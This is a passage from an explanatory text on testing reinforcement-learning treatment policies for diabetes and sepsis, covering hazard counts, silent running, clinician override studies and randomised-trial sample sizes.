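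To decide how many patients the trial needed, the researchers used published studies and their own hospital's data to estimate how much glucose falls when clinicians optimise the insulin. They expected average glucose to start at 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5. Under RL-DITR, it started at 11.1 and fell by 2.5, the same drop they had expected without the program.

A program that matches specialists could still help on wards that have none, and the researchers suggest RL-DITR for junior doctors and doctors who don't specialize in diabetes. But showing that benefit would also require a comparison with what those doctors achieve on their own.

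The safety result is also uncertain because the trial was small. Even if 17% of such patients would have severe hypoglycaemia under the policy, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cases among 16. Doctors also rejected about one recommendation in ten, so the trial tested RL-DITR combined with doctors' supervision. Wang and colleagues call for a large randomised trial at several hospitals.

### Why glucose is easier to test than survival

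A glucose reading shows within hours whether an insulin dose was too high or too low, and the next dose can correct the mistake. Sixteen patients measured seven times a day for five days provide 560 readings. A sepsis trial that measures 90-day survival gets only one yes-or-no result from each patient, after dozens of treatment decisions. If a patient dies, nobody can tell which of those decisions, if any, mattered.

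A controlled trial with glucose as its outcome can be fairly small. At the end of the RL-DITR trial, the standard deviation of average glucose was 2.4 mmol/L. With that much variation, a trial would need about 90 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 mmol/L between RL-DITR and ordinary care, or about 360 per group for a difference of 0.5 mmol/L. Glucose also has a known target range, and good simulators exist, including the one Frost and colleagues used for their simulated insulin trial.

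Glucose is convenient to measure, but it is only a stand-in for what patients care about. Five days of better readings do not show that a patient will have fewer complications years later. Similarly, in the vasopressin trials, the drug reduced the need for norepinephrine without clearly preventing deaths. A sepsis policy could be tested quickly on blood pressure or lactate, but a good result would not show whether it saves lives.

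### Testing for known hazards

A survival trial is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to look for dangerous faults first. The cheapest way is to list situations in which a certain decision would be hazardous and count how often the policy makes that decision in them. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, using records from MIMIC-III. The team included Komorowski and Faisal, two of the AI Clinician's developers. Pressures in the table are in mmHg.

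| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which clinicians made this decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| Highest vasopressor dose, with arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with low pressure in both the arteries and the large veins | 661 | 54% |
| Highest fluid dose, with adequate arterial pressure, high venous pressure and more than 10 litres of surplus fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

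Clinicians made one of these decisions 21,489 times across 984,269 decision points. The AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times. It did better than the clinicians in three of the four situations, and in the third row the difference was not statistically significant.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for every hazardous decision, which reduced the count to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' figure. The improvement is unsurprising, because the new reward penalised exactly the decisions counted in the test, and a fixed rule blocking those four decisions would have reduced the count to zero.

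A hazard test avoids most of the problems of off-policy evaluation because it needs no importance weights and no estimate of survival. The same study's off-policy estimates were 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. If the rewards were still +100 for survival and −100 for death, the first estimate would mean that almost nobody died and the last, leaving the penalties aside, would mean that half of the clinicians' patients died, but neither result is credible.

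The comparison with clinicians is less reliable than the count. Clinicians who left low blood pressure untreated tended to do so in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, and may have had good reason to tolerate it. Some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the records may not include the reason for a decision, though they selected the data to limit this problem.

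A hazard test also finds only the dangers that somebody has listed. The AI Clinician's potentially harmful advice for the bypass patient described earlier would have passed all four checks. The recommended fluid was 212 ml an hour, below the limit of 240. The AI Clinician also recommended a vasopressor, but most of her measurements were normal, and the test flags a vasopressor only when blood pressure is high and the dose is at its maximum.

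### Silent running beside clinicians

In silent running, the policy receives live data and calculates a recommendation for each current patient, but the treating doctors don't see it. Bad recommendations therefore can't harm anyone, and researchers can compare the recommendations with what the doctors do.

This stage is useful for exposing faults in the inputs. Past records are complete by the time anyone analyses them, but on a ward the latest lactate result may be six hours old and a nurse may not yet have charted the last dose. This difference can also expose look-ahead bias in the training data. Researchers can also spot wrong units and broken connections to monitors. When a recommendation looks odd, they can ask the doctor about it the same day and may learn of a reason, such as a decision to begin comfort care, that was never entered in the database.

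Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, tried a version of this comparison on the records of ten patients. Three intensive-care consultants read each patient's data and entered the doses they would give and how uncertain they were. The researchers then checked how often other doses fell outside the range that any of the three would accept.

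| Source of the dose | Vasopressor doses that no consultant would accept | Fluid doses that no consultant would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor in the record | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| AI Clinician's model | 23.3% | 10.0% |
| New policy | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 30 decisions, so the AI Clinician's model recommended an unacceptable vasopressor dose about seven times and the other two sources about once each. This is a useful warning, though the study was very small. Fluid doses that no consultant would accept were more common among those the doctors in the records gave than among those either policy recommended. Li and colleagues suggest that such cases may point to events missing from the data. If so, the consultants lacked the same information as the programs, and their agreement with a policy would not reveal the gap.

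Silent running can't show what would happen to patients under the policy, because doctors still choose the treatment. If the policy recommends a high dose and the doctor gives a low one, researchers see only the outcome of the low dose. They could apply off-policy evaluation to the new data, but they would face the same lack of overlap and the same hidden confounders as before.

### Advice that doctors can refuse

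Once doctors see the recommendations, patients' safety depends partly on whether the doctors notice the bad ones. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues studied this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), using a mock ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. For each patient, the doctor then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI program and could change the doses. The researchers had invented all six recommendations and made two of them unsafe.

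The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. Including requests for a senior opinion, they would have challenged 92% of the unsafe recommendations, leaving about 6 of 76 that nobody would have questioned.

Doctors would probably miss more unsafe doses in practice. Those in the study were extreme, which Festor and colleagues say may have made them easier to catch. The doctors also saw unsafe advice a third of the time and knew that nobody had yet tested the program on real patients. After months of sensible advice, they might check it less carefully. Eye-tracking also suggested that they did not look back at the monitor or the chart more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one.

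Suppose a real program makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, doctors would stop about 8 of the unsafe ones but also about 287 of the safe ones. If the program's advice is better than usual care, patients would lose much of its benefit.

A study at this stage can show which advice doctors reject, how much time they spend on it and whether they use the program as its developers intended. It reveals less about the policy's most unusual recommendations, which matter most if the policy is meant to improve on current practice. Doctors are likely to accept advice that resembles their own plan and refuse the rest, so few patients receive the treatments whose effects are unknown.

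### How large a randomised trial would have to be

Finding out whether a policy saves lives requires a randomised trial of its advice. Even a program that only gives warnings may need one. Festor and colleagues mention an alert for kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes in real use.

The number of patients depends mainly on the size of the benefit. In the AI Clinician's data, 22.5% of patients died within 90 days. Suppose a policy could lower this to 20.5%, which would save one life for every 50 patients treated. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is

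n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two groups, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.225 and p₂ = 0.205, the result is about 6,600 patients per group. A standard correction for deaths being whole numbers raises this to about 6,700 per group, or 13,400 in all. The table also gives corrected figures for two other cases.

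| Deaths without the policy | Deaths with the policy | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 16.4% | 2% | 75 |
| 22.5% | 20.5% | 6,700 |
| 22.5% | 21.5% | 27,100 |

The first row applies if the AI Clinician's score on the eRI database is accurate. A team that believed this score might plan a trial with 150 patients. If the true benefit were two percentage points, that trial would have only about a 6% chance of finding a significant difference. An inflated retrospective score can therefore lead a team to abandon a useful policy, even if it never leads to a harmful treatment.

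The last row assumes that doctors follow only part of the advice. If refusals cut the benefit from two percentage points to one, the trial needs four times as many patients. It also needs more patients if the policy mostly recommends what doctors would have chosen anyway, because patients who would get the same treatment in both groups cannot contribute to a difference between them.

Large trials are possible when they are part of ordinary care, as VASSPR was. Its design, in which whole hospitals switch between strategies, would also suit a trial of a treatment policy. If patients were randomized individually, a doctor who learns from the program's advice for one patient may apply it to the next, who is supposed to receive usual care. Switching whole hospitals would require more patients than the formula gives, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

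Even a successful trial with 6,700 patients in the treated group would probably not reveal a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. Hospitals also change their drugs, equipment and charting habits, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a program's performance can decline as a result. Retraining the program on newer records may help, but the retrained version can recommend different treatments from the one tested in the trial.
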